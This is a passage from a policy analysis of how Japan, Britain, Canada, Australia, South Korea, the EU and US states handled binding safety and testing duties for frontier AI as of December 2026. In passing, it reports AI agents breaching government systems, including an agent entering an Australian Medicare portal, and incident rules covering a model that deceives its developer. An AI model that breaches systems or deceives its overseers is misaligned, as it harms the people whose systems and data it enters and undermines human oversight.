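The outline that a government AI panel presented on 27 November would apply to services that are capable enough to cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan to present a risk there. The panel mentioned training compute as a possible measure of capability, according to the news site Infobae, which draws on several press accounts. The outline set no compute threshold or minimum number of users.

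Foreign companies would have the same duties as Japanese ones. Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The law would not cover services with no intended users in Japan and no other link to the country. The working group also thought that a company that only builds another developer's model into its product should not automatically have all the same duties, because the original developer is better placed to make the model safe.

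The condition about local users leaves the same gap as a British law limited to models on sale. Japan's own law would give it no clear right to information about a model that only American organisations could use.

#### What companies would have to do

Providers would have to guard against misuse of their services for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, for example by blocking answers that help with such attacks. For AI that is particularly good at hacking, they might also have to check users' identities or other characteristics. The government would put technical details in guidelines, which it can update more quickly than a statute.

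They would also have to report serious harm, or a concrete risk of it, to the government. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* says this includes incidents in which an AI system itself malfunctions. The panel had not chosen a deadline, but it cited California's usual limit of 15 days and the 72 hours allowed by laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois. Akihisa Shiozaki, the Cabinet Office's state minister responsible for the review, said the aim was to let the state gather enough information about AI when necessary or in an emergency.

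The outline excludes direct penalties for what a company does, or fails to do, in AI research and use. Enforcement would instead proceed in steps:

1. The government recommends that a provider correct a problem with its safety measures.
2. If the provider ignores the recommendation without a good reason, the government orders it to act.
3. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

A provider could also face a penalty for refusing a government request for a report. This would address a problem under Article 16, when some companies did not cooperate with inquiries. If officials discovered that a chatbot was giving users working instructions for an attack on a power company, they would recommend stronger safeguards, and a provider that installed them would face no penalty for having released a dangerous service. The procedure helps get problems fixed, but it gives companies little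 reason to look for them before officials do.

The newspaper Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen, about US$627,000. The official text contains no figure and leaves the amount to be set by comparison with Japan's other digital laws. A fine of that size would be about thirty times South Korea's maximum, but still trivial for a large frontier developer. The working group's papers list maximum penalties of $1 million in civil cases under American state laws and 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million in the EU. As in South Korea, a large developer would probably care more about its reputation and local customers than about the fine.

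#### Whether testing would be compulsory

The outline did not include a duty to test models. The working group's version of 18 November listed safety measures, reports, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for the safety institute, which already evaluates models. By 27 November the panel was considering whether to let the institute carry out technical investigations. It had not decided whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises, although Nikkei had earlier reported that they might inspect companies with weak safeguards.

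The other duties would in practice require some testing, because a developer cannot know whether its model blocks requests for help with an attack unless someone tries such requests. But this would test only the model's safeguards, as the test in Canada's amended bill does. The bill or the guidelines might add a dangerous-capability evaluation. Officials might also be able to recommend one in a particular case, and then order it.

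Deciding who is covered could also require testing models' capability. One working group member argued that compute alone would become a poor measure, since developers would need less of it over time to reach the same capability. If Japan measured capability directly, someone would have to test models near the threshold to find out whether the law applied. The outline did not assign that job or require developers to give the tester access.

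Japan was therefore planning binding safety duties, which might or might not include a duty to test. The government intended to consult the public on the outline and then submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary session of parliament.

#### The meeting in France

Japan was more cautious about an international text that autumn. On 9 November, two days before officials presented their first draft of the new duties, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke by video at a meeting on AI security hosted by France. She said Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and deepen its cooperation with other countries on risk assessment. But Japan did not sign the meeting's final document. The Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad reports that Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara explained that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at that stage.

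Kihara's explanation is plausible, because the working group had only just begun to decide what the Japanese approach would be. But we can't tell from it whether the government found the document too strict, too weak or simply too specific. The refusal is poor evidence that Japan opposed binding duties, since its own officials proposed some the same week. Japan's signing of the Paris declaration in February 2025 is also weak evidence of what it was prepared to put into law.

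### Two committees and an unwritten bill in Britain

In the UK, the demand for binding law came from Parliament. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, a report with a more detailed plan for frontier models.

Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs heard evidence that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Outside evaluators had no guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Former employees described commercial pressure, contracts and financial incentives that could discourage staff from raising concerns. This matters for testing because evaluators who rely on what a company chooses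 to disclose may need its employees to tell them what it left out.

The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Any significant change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This reassessment rule would address the problem with Mythos Preview, whose later version completed attacks that the first could not.

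A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could require developers to have outsiders check their safety claims. It could also halt dangerous training runs and tests, delay or ban a release, and shut down a service that nobody could make safe.

These powers would take the UK to step six, well beyond what Peter Kyle proposed in 2024. The committee wanted ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, the institute to provide the technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the result. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator could protect its working relationship with developers, though developers may be less open with testers whose findings could lead a regulator to block a product.

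The committee, like Albanese, argued that safeguards would help growth. It thought effective protection would give businesses, especially small ones, more confidence to use AI.

Andy Burnham responded to the growing danger mostly through diplomacy. At his first party conference as Labour leader, he had promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and then develop a global code, Breese reports. On 30 November he told the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister, that countries must agree that humans always retain control over AI. His proposed agreement, the "Manchester Compact", would have four guardrails:

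1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The third guardrail is close to the committee's demand for independent verification. But 10 Downing Street's account of the statement does not say that any country would have to put this guardrail into law. The AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and responsible in the meantime.

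In that statement he committed the government to passing only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and did not promise one on frontier AI. The cyber bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules are meant to protect the targets of attacks, and would not require AI developers to test whether their models can carry out attacks.

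After a recent breach at the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work. He ordered a review of cyber defences across government. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Better defences are a reasonable response to human attackers, who may use AI models from companies Britain cannot regulate. But the extra money for testing did not give the institute a right of access to the models it was supposed to test.

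The committee had anticipated this kind of policy. It asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on access to models, but insisted that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham could still introduce a bill, and the Cabinet committee on AI that he announced and would chair would be an obvious place to settle any disagreements over it. By 4 December, however, the government had not announced a text or a date.

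### Canada's technology stability board

In September, Mark Carney also spoke to other leaders about creating a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. He had not announced what powers it would have, whether it would test models, or whether its decisions would bind developers. Such a board would have difficulty obtaining American models unless the United States joined, but US membership might make it harder to agree on compulsory tests.

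Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country was "advocating alongside our partners", according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading those efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots. He also mentioned C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on building safer AI.

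Neither of Solomon's examples was a substitute for a testing duty. The chatbot rules are binding but do not cover frontier models as such, while Bengio's research may lead to safer models but does not give anyone the right to examine existing ones. Breese lists Canada, Australia and the United States among the countries where AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies, yet Solomon did not announce a frontier bill in response to the warnings that September.

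### Where the plans stood on 4 December 2026

| Status | Measure | Would it compel frontier testing? | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | South Korea's Article 32 | Yes, by the developer | Four, although fines are suspended |
| **Introduced** | Canada's Bill C-34 | No, it covers certain chatbots | None for frontier testing |
| **Announced** | Australia's AI Standards | Yes, by independent evaluators | Five |
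| **Announced** | Japan's amendment to its AI act | Not expressly | Four only if the final law adds an assessment |
| **Recommended** | The Commons committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Yes, with independent verification | Six |
| **Proposed abroad** | Burnham's Manchester Compact and Carney's stability board | Undecided | None yet |

The British select committee's proposal was the most demanding, but it was among the least likely to become law soon because the government does not have to accept a committee's recommendations. Australia's plan had the prime minister's support, but he still had to turn a short list of duties into a bill. Until that happened, none of the four governments could compel a developer to let its institute test a frontier model.

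### What the reversals suggest about the earlier retreat

In September the Trump administration was still angry about Australian rules for social media and news. Two months later the Australian government announced duties that would fall mainly on American companies, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of regulating them. If fear of Washington had been the main reason for dropping binding duties, one would expect the plans to return when American pressure eased, and it is not clear that it had.

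The reversal is less conclusive about a milder fear, that of provoking an argument. The Medicare breach gave Albanese a public reason to act that he had lacked in December 2025, and he may have become willing to risk an argument he had previously avoided. He also drew encouragement from the US midterm elections, which many people treated as a vote on data centres and AI regulation. He said the results reflected what his government had argued in July about companies needing public support. But he had begun to change course months before Americans voted.

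Australia's new plan fits reasonably well with the Productivity Commission's advice to legislate only where existing law leaves a gap. The breach exposed such a gap, because companies could choose whether to tell the government what their agents had done. The new duties would apply only to frontier companies and avoid much of the overlap that the commission had criticised in the guardrails. A government could sincerely reject a broad law and still consistently support this one. It is less clear whether the government had been looking for the gap, since ministers acted on frontier models only after an agent entered one of their own systems.

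Japan's reversal also looks more like a response to new evidence than the return of a suppressed plan. The working group justified binding rules by citing growing concern in 2026 about attacks and unexpected AI behaviour, companies' failure to cooperate with inquiries, and the duties that California and the EU already imposed. But it kept the policy of promoting AI and rejected general regulation of AI development. Japan already preferred light rules before Trump returned to office, and the working group kept that preference while making an exception for a small group of services.

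The reference to California and the EU allows another explanation. Japan may have wanted to avoid going first, and by late 2026 it could follow rules that many of the same developers already had to obey. That would lower both the cost to companies and the risk of a dispute with Washington, so this explanation is consistent with Japan having held back either by its own choice or because it feared US pressure.

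By November, the fear of losing suppliers or investment had become less convincing, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had accepted the case for compulsory incident reports in Australia, and Anthropic had asked Japan for binding rules. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further and called for laws requiring risk assessments, and testing and audits by a government body or an approved third party, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Under his proposal, authorities could also block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk was unacceptable.

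Amodei published his proposals after Australia and Japan had announced their plans, so his proposals cannot have prompted those plans. He was also discussing American federal and state law, and a developer might support one American testing regime but object to separate ones in every country it serves. Anthropic told the Japanese working group that it wanted a single evaluation to count everywhere. Google still opposed duties before release. Even so, a minister would have found it harder in November 2026 than in early 2025 to argue that a narrow testing law would drive frontier developers away.

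That change makes the reversals harder to interpret, because some companies became more willing to accept regulation in the same months that their models gave governments more reason to regulate. A minister who had always followed the evidence would have moved towards binding duties then, and so would one who had wanted them earlier but feared the companies' reaction.

Britain's retreat is harder to explain as a choice on the merits. Burnham accepted that the dangers were growing and that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and his own institute had warned him that oversight might fall behind. Yet he asked other countries to agree to this principle before promising to put it into British law. He may have believed that a national law would achieve little on its own, or worried about losing the access the institute still had. He had also been prime minister for only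 about four months and may not have had time to settle a bill.

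## Comparing the governments that legislated with those that held back

Any factor that explains why the four countries held back should be absent, or at least weaker, in places that legislated. South Korea is the closest comparison because it is also a middle power. The European Union and three American states are less similar, but they kept or passed duties for frontier developers while the Trump administration was hostile to such rules.

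### Frontier duties in the EU and three American states

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). Systemic risk means, roughly, that a model is so capable and widely used that its failures could harm society as a whole. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists duties to notify the Commission, reduce the risks and report incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can do the evaluation themselves, which puts the EU at step four on the scale of legal force, alongside South Korea but with much larger fines.

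The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, did postpone the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Rules of that kind made up most of the Canadian and Australian plans. The EU kept its testing duties for frontier AI, which those plans barely covered.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as South Korea's. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

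The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 set no specific standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess the risks. A developer could therefore comply while testing very little. But developers must also follow their own frameworks, so a promise to test becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. This resembles Peter Kyle's idea of making voluntary agreements binding, except that no government body gets access to the models. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or their own suspicions.

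New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, eight days after Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version closely follows California's law and has no audit requirement.

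State assembly member Alex Bores claimed in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that New York had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the act. The act did survive, but it lost the audit requirement, one of its strongest duties. Hochul's stated objection was to the drafting, so this loss is not clear evidence of federal pressure. The state is also setting up a university centre to evaluate advanced AI systems and help officials review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

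Illinois restored the audit in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. But the auditor does not have to test any models. If a developer had committed in its framework to 500 attempts to get weapons advice out of a model, the auditor could simply check that the developer had made them, so a developer that had committed to little could pass easily.

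| | Testing | Disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Yes, by the provider | Mainly to the Commission | Not under Article 55 |
| **California** | Only what the developer's framework promises | Framework, risk summaries and incident reports | No |
| **New York, from 2027** | Only what the developer's framework promises | Framework, risk summaries and incident reports | No |
| **Illinois, with frameworks and audits from 2028** | Only what the developer's framework promises | Framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Yes, every year, of compliance |

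### The four causes against the record of five countries

The trade figures below are approximate shares of goods exports in 2024.

| | Canada | UK | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exports going to the US** | Three-quarters | A sixth | A twentieth | A fifth | Just under a fifth |
| **Home frontier industry** | Small, led by Cohere | Google DeepMind, which has an American owner | None | Small, with state support | Several developers |
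| **Safety institute** | Since November 2024 | Since November 2023 | Since 2026 | Since February 2024 | Since November 2024 |
| **Draft in January 2025** | Lapsed in committee | Promised but unpublished | Consultation over, no bill | Light law recommended | Already passed |
| **Elections and changes of leader** | Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election in April | Labour won the July 2024 election; Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 | Albanese won re-election in May 2025 | Ishiba took office in October 2024 and Takaichi in October 2025 | Assembly impeached Yoon in December 2024; Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 election |
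| **Outcome by 4 December 2026** | No frontier duty | No frontier duty | No duty yet, but a plan | Law without penalties, and a plan for stricter duties | Binding duty, fines suspended |

#### US pressure

Exposure to American trade does not match which governments legislated. Japan and South Korea send similar shares of their exports to the United States, and both rely on it for defence, yet only South Korea passed binding duties. Australia depends least on exports to the United States and still dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails.

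Washington has other ways to apply pressure. Brookings lists licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts and the use of security relationships as possible US responses if middle powers built up AI capacity together. Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 American-designed chips. But South Korea is exposed to the same kinds of pressure and kept Article 32 anyway, so exposure alone cannot explain why the others had no such duty.

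A smaller role for American pressure is more plausible, given the timing. The EU and South Korea had finished legislating before Trump returned to office. The later frontier laws were American state laws, which Trump could challenge in court but not punish with tariffs. Of the governments compared here, none that faced possible trade retaliation passed a new frontier duty between his inauguration and December 2026. This pattern fits the view that pressure stopped new laws but could not undo old ones. It also fits the view that governments became more interested in growth in 2025 for their own reasons.

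#### The Paris summit

The Paris summit explains the least. South Korea and the EU both signed its declaration and kept their frontier duties, and New York and Illinois legislated after the summit had shifted its focus away from safety. That shift may have made it less embarrassing to delay a bill, particularly for the UK, which had started the summit series.

#### Fear of losing investment

South Korea also wanted AI investment, enough to triple its AI budget. California had more to lose than any of the five countries because many leading developers are based there. Both legislated, so wanting investment does not by itself stop a government from imposing a binding duty.

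Fear of losing investment may, however, have made the duties lighter. If it had any effect, it better explains why the laws that passed are weak than why other governments passed none. California prescribes no tests, New York dropped its audit requirement, and South Korea's maximum fine is tiny. New York's highest penalty is $3 million, which Anthropic would earn within half an hour at its mid-2026 rate of revenue.

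#### Reliance on safety institutes

Canada and South Korea opened their institutes in the same month, and South Korea wrote its institute into the same act as its binding duties. New York is building an evaluation centre to support its law. A government can therefore have both an institute and binding duties, and expert testers probably make a testing law easier to run. Australia had no institute when it dropped its guardrails, so it was relying at most on a plan to create one.

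Reliance on an institute is a serious explanation only for Britain, whose institute was large and already testing new models. Even there, it better explains why ministers felt less urgency than why they never gave the institute a right of access. The United States needs such a right less because it has other ways to influence developers. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes how Washington used government contracts and export controls to pressure Anthropic without an AI statute. A June 2026 executive order also set up a nominally voluntary process for federal officials to see some frontier models early. Middle powers have much less influence of this kind over American developers, so they need a law more.

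### Rival explanations

#### Crowded agendas

Lack of parliamentary time explains why Canada's bill lapsed when it did, but it explains little of what followed, because Carney's government found time for bills on chatbots and privacy. The British government also had many other priorities, but the South Korean Assembly passed its act within two weeks of impeaching a president. When a government lacks time for a bill, it has usually chosen to put other bills first, and the reasons for that choice still need explaining.

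#### Bills that were too broad

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies Canada's bill as a hybrid because it covered both AI technology itself and particular uses of it, such as health care. A hybrid gives more industries a reason to object than the American state laws do, since those cover only developers of very large models. New York's law became easier to pass once Hochul aligned it with California's. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk duties also suggests that the broad parts of AI laws are the hardest to sustain.

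The breadth of the proposed legislation is a good explanation for why Canada and Australia held back, but not for why the UK and Japan did. The UK's promised bill covered a handful of companies, and the outline from Japan's ruling party applied only to designated developers. Broad legislation could also pass, as South Korea's act did with its duties included in a package of support for industry.

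#### Leaving the job to larger jurisdictions

A small country might leave other governments to regulate the same developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three state laws reach any developer with users in those states, in effect every major frontier developer. DLA Piper (2026) sees the laws as an emerging US national transparency standard. People in Sydney or Toronto can read the frameworks that California requires developers to publish, and they benefit from any safeguards built into models sold everywhere.

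This may have influenced Australia, whose economic advisers wanted it to follow international standards. It cannot explain Britain's delay in early 2025, because California had not yet passed its law, although the EU had passed its own. It also leaves a gap, as the Medicare breach showed. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agent entered the portal in June 2026, but Australia's government did not hear about the breach until September.

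The newer state laws would probably not have helped much. New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A breach with minor consequences would probably not qualify. Reports also go to state officials. New York's officials may pass them to other government bodies but don't have to, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), so the Australian government would still have depended on someone else deciding to tell it.

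#### Doubt that a small market can bind a foreign developer

In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that companies have to obey rules covering 450 million Europeans or 330 million Americans, but that Canada's market is too small to compel them in the same way. They want Canada to work on mutual recognition, so that an assessment made for one country counts in another. They also worry about the cost to Canadian technology firms, 85 per cent of which have fewer than ten employees.

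A frontier duty with a compute threshold would exempt those small firms. Mutual recognition would still need a Canadian rule that a foreign assessment could satisfy. Without one, a developer could share its European results with Canada voluntarily, but Canada could not require it to.

The argument about market size is weaker than it looks, because Illinois and South Korea both legislated. Illinois has fewer than half as many people as Australia, and South Korea has fewer than Britain or Japan. Unlike a foreign country's law, however, Illinois's law operates inside the American market and American courts can enforce it. South Korea has not yet tried to penalise a foreign developer under Article 32. Ministers in Ottawa and Canberra could therefore reasonably have doubted that a national law would work, though ministers in London and Tokyo had less reason to doubt it.

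### A verdict on each country

The choice and chill explanations can be tested against each government's timing, stated reasons, substitutes for binding duties and later behaviour. In most of these countries, some of this evidence fits choice and some fits chill, so the verdict for each country is a matter of degree.

#### Japan: probably a principled choice

Japan preferred voluntary rules in 2021 and publicly gave the same reasons for years. The ruling party's stricter outline lost ground during 2024, when the Biden administration still required American developers to report their own test results, so Japan is unlikely to have rejected it out of fear of Washington. Just Security suggests that Japan worried most about economic decline in an ageing society, and that its law grew out of that worry. Officials proposed penalties when companies failed to cooperate and the danger grew, as one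 would expect of a government that follows the evidence.

The best objection is that this long-standing preference may reflect caution towards foreign suppliers and investors. But if the government had privately wanted stricter rules, its own plans should show some sign of it, and the known pressure for penalties came from a party team rather than the government.

#### Australia: more likely choice than chill

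The government consulted, received independent advice against a broad law and largely followed it. After a serious incident, it proposed a narrower law, even though the American administration was still complaining about the country's other technology rules. Only the explanation that a safety institute substituted for binding law fits this case poorly, because the institute was small and opened late.

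This verdict covers the guardrails as a whole. Ministers could have kept the duties for frontier developers when they dropped the rest, and someone who suspects that Washington deterred them can reasonably ask why they didn't. They may have overlooked the option, or they may have been willing to defy Washington only over popular policies.

#### Canada: domestic politics, then an open question

The bill lapsed because of domestic politics, but it is harder to tell why the government did not revive it. Canada is far more exposed to American trade than the other four, and its government was negotiating under the threat of tariffs. It has not said why it left out frontier testing in particular, and its later policy changed little as the danger grew. All of this is consistent with American trade pressure having deterred the government from regulating.

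But Evan Solomon announced Canada's move away from regulation before Trump broke off trade talks over the digital services tax, so Canada's concession on the tax did not cause that move. The failed bill was also unpopular at home, and a government could have decided on the merits to regulate chatbots first. Bill C-34, which includes fines for chatbot companies, is still the best objection to the theory that US pressure deterred regulation, although child safety is a more popular cause than frontier testing.

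#### The UK: chill probably contributed

The timing of the delay and the unnamed Labour sources both suggest American influence, though neither is strong evidence. The government first said it was refining the proposals. It later said it was relying on existing law, and then cited copyright and a shortage of data centres. A government that had decided on the merits should have been able to explain its decision more consistently. Ministers also did not commit to a law when their own institute warned them of serious danger.

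But the bill was already late before Trump took office, and Britain spent far more on its voluntary substitute than any of the others did. A minister who thought a statute would spoil a good working relationship with developers might have done the same. This is the best objection, and it makes chill unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, it does not explain well why ministers kept saying they might legislate when they could have defended the voluntary system as the better policy.

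#### South Korea: a choice to legislate, with some doubt about enforcement

South Korea passed its law and has kept Article 32, so any chilling effect was limited to enforcement. The strongest argument against even that effect is that Korean companies also wanted the grace period.

### Why five cases cannot settle the question

South Korea, the only one of the five countries to pass a binding duty, differed from the other four in several ways. It had its own frontier industry, its law included many benefits for business, and its legislature voted before Trump's inauguration. We cannot tell from comparing five countries which of these factors mattered most, or whether all three were necessary. A larger set of countries would help, but few others were considering frontier duties at the same time.

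The decisions also influenced one another. South Korea chose its compute threshold with American rules in mind, and the EU's delays reportedly encouraged it to adopt a grace period. Australia wanted to follow larger markets, and Japan's officials cited California and the EU when they proposed binding duties. If the four governments that held back were all waiting for others to act, or all reacting to Trump's revocation of the American reporting rules, their restraint is closer to one observation than to four.

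The result also depends on what counts as legislating. South Korea belongs with the governments that acted because it has a legal duty backed by a penalty. But if only duties that a regulator was actively enforcing counted, South Korea would look much like the other four in December 2026, leaving little difference for its home industry or its early vote to explain.
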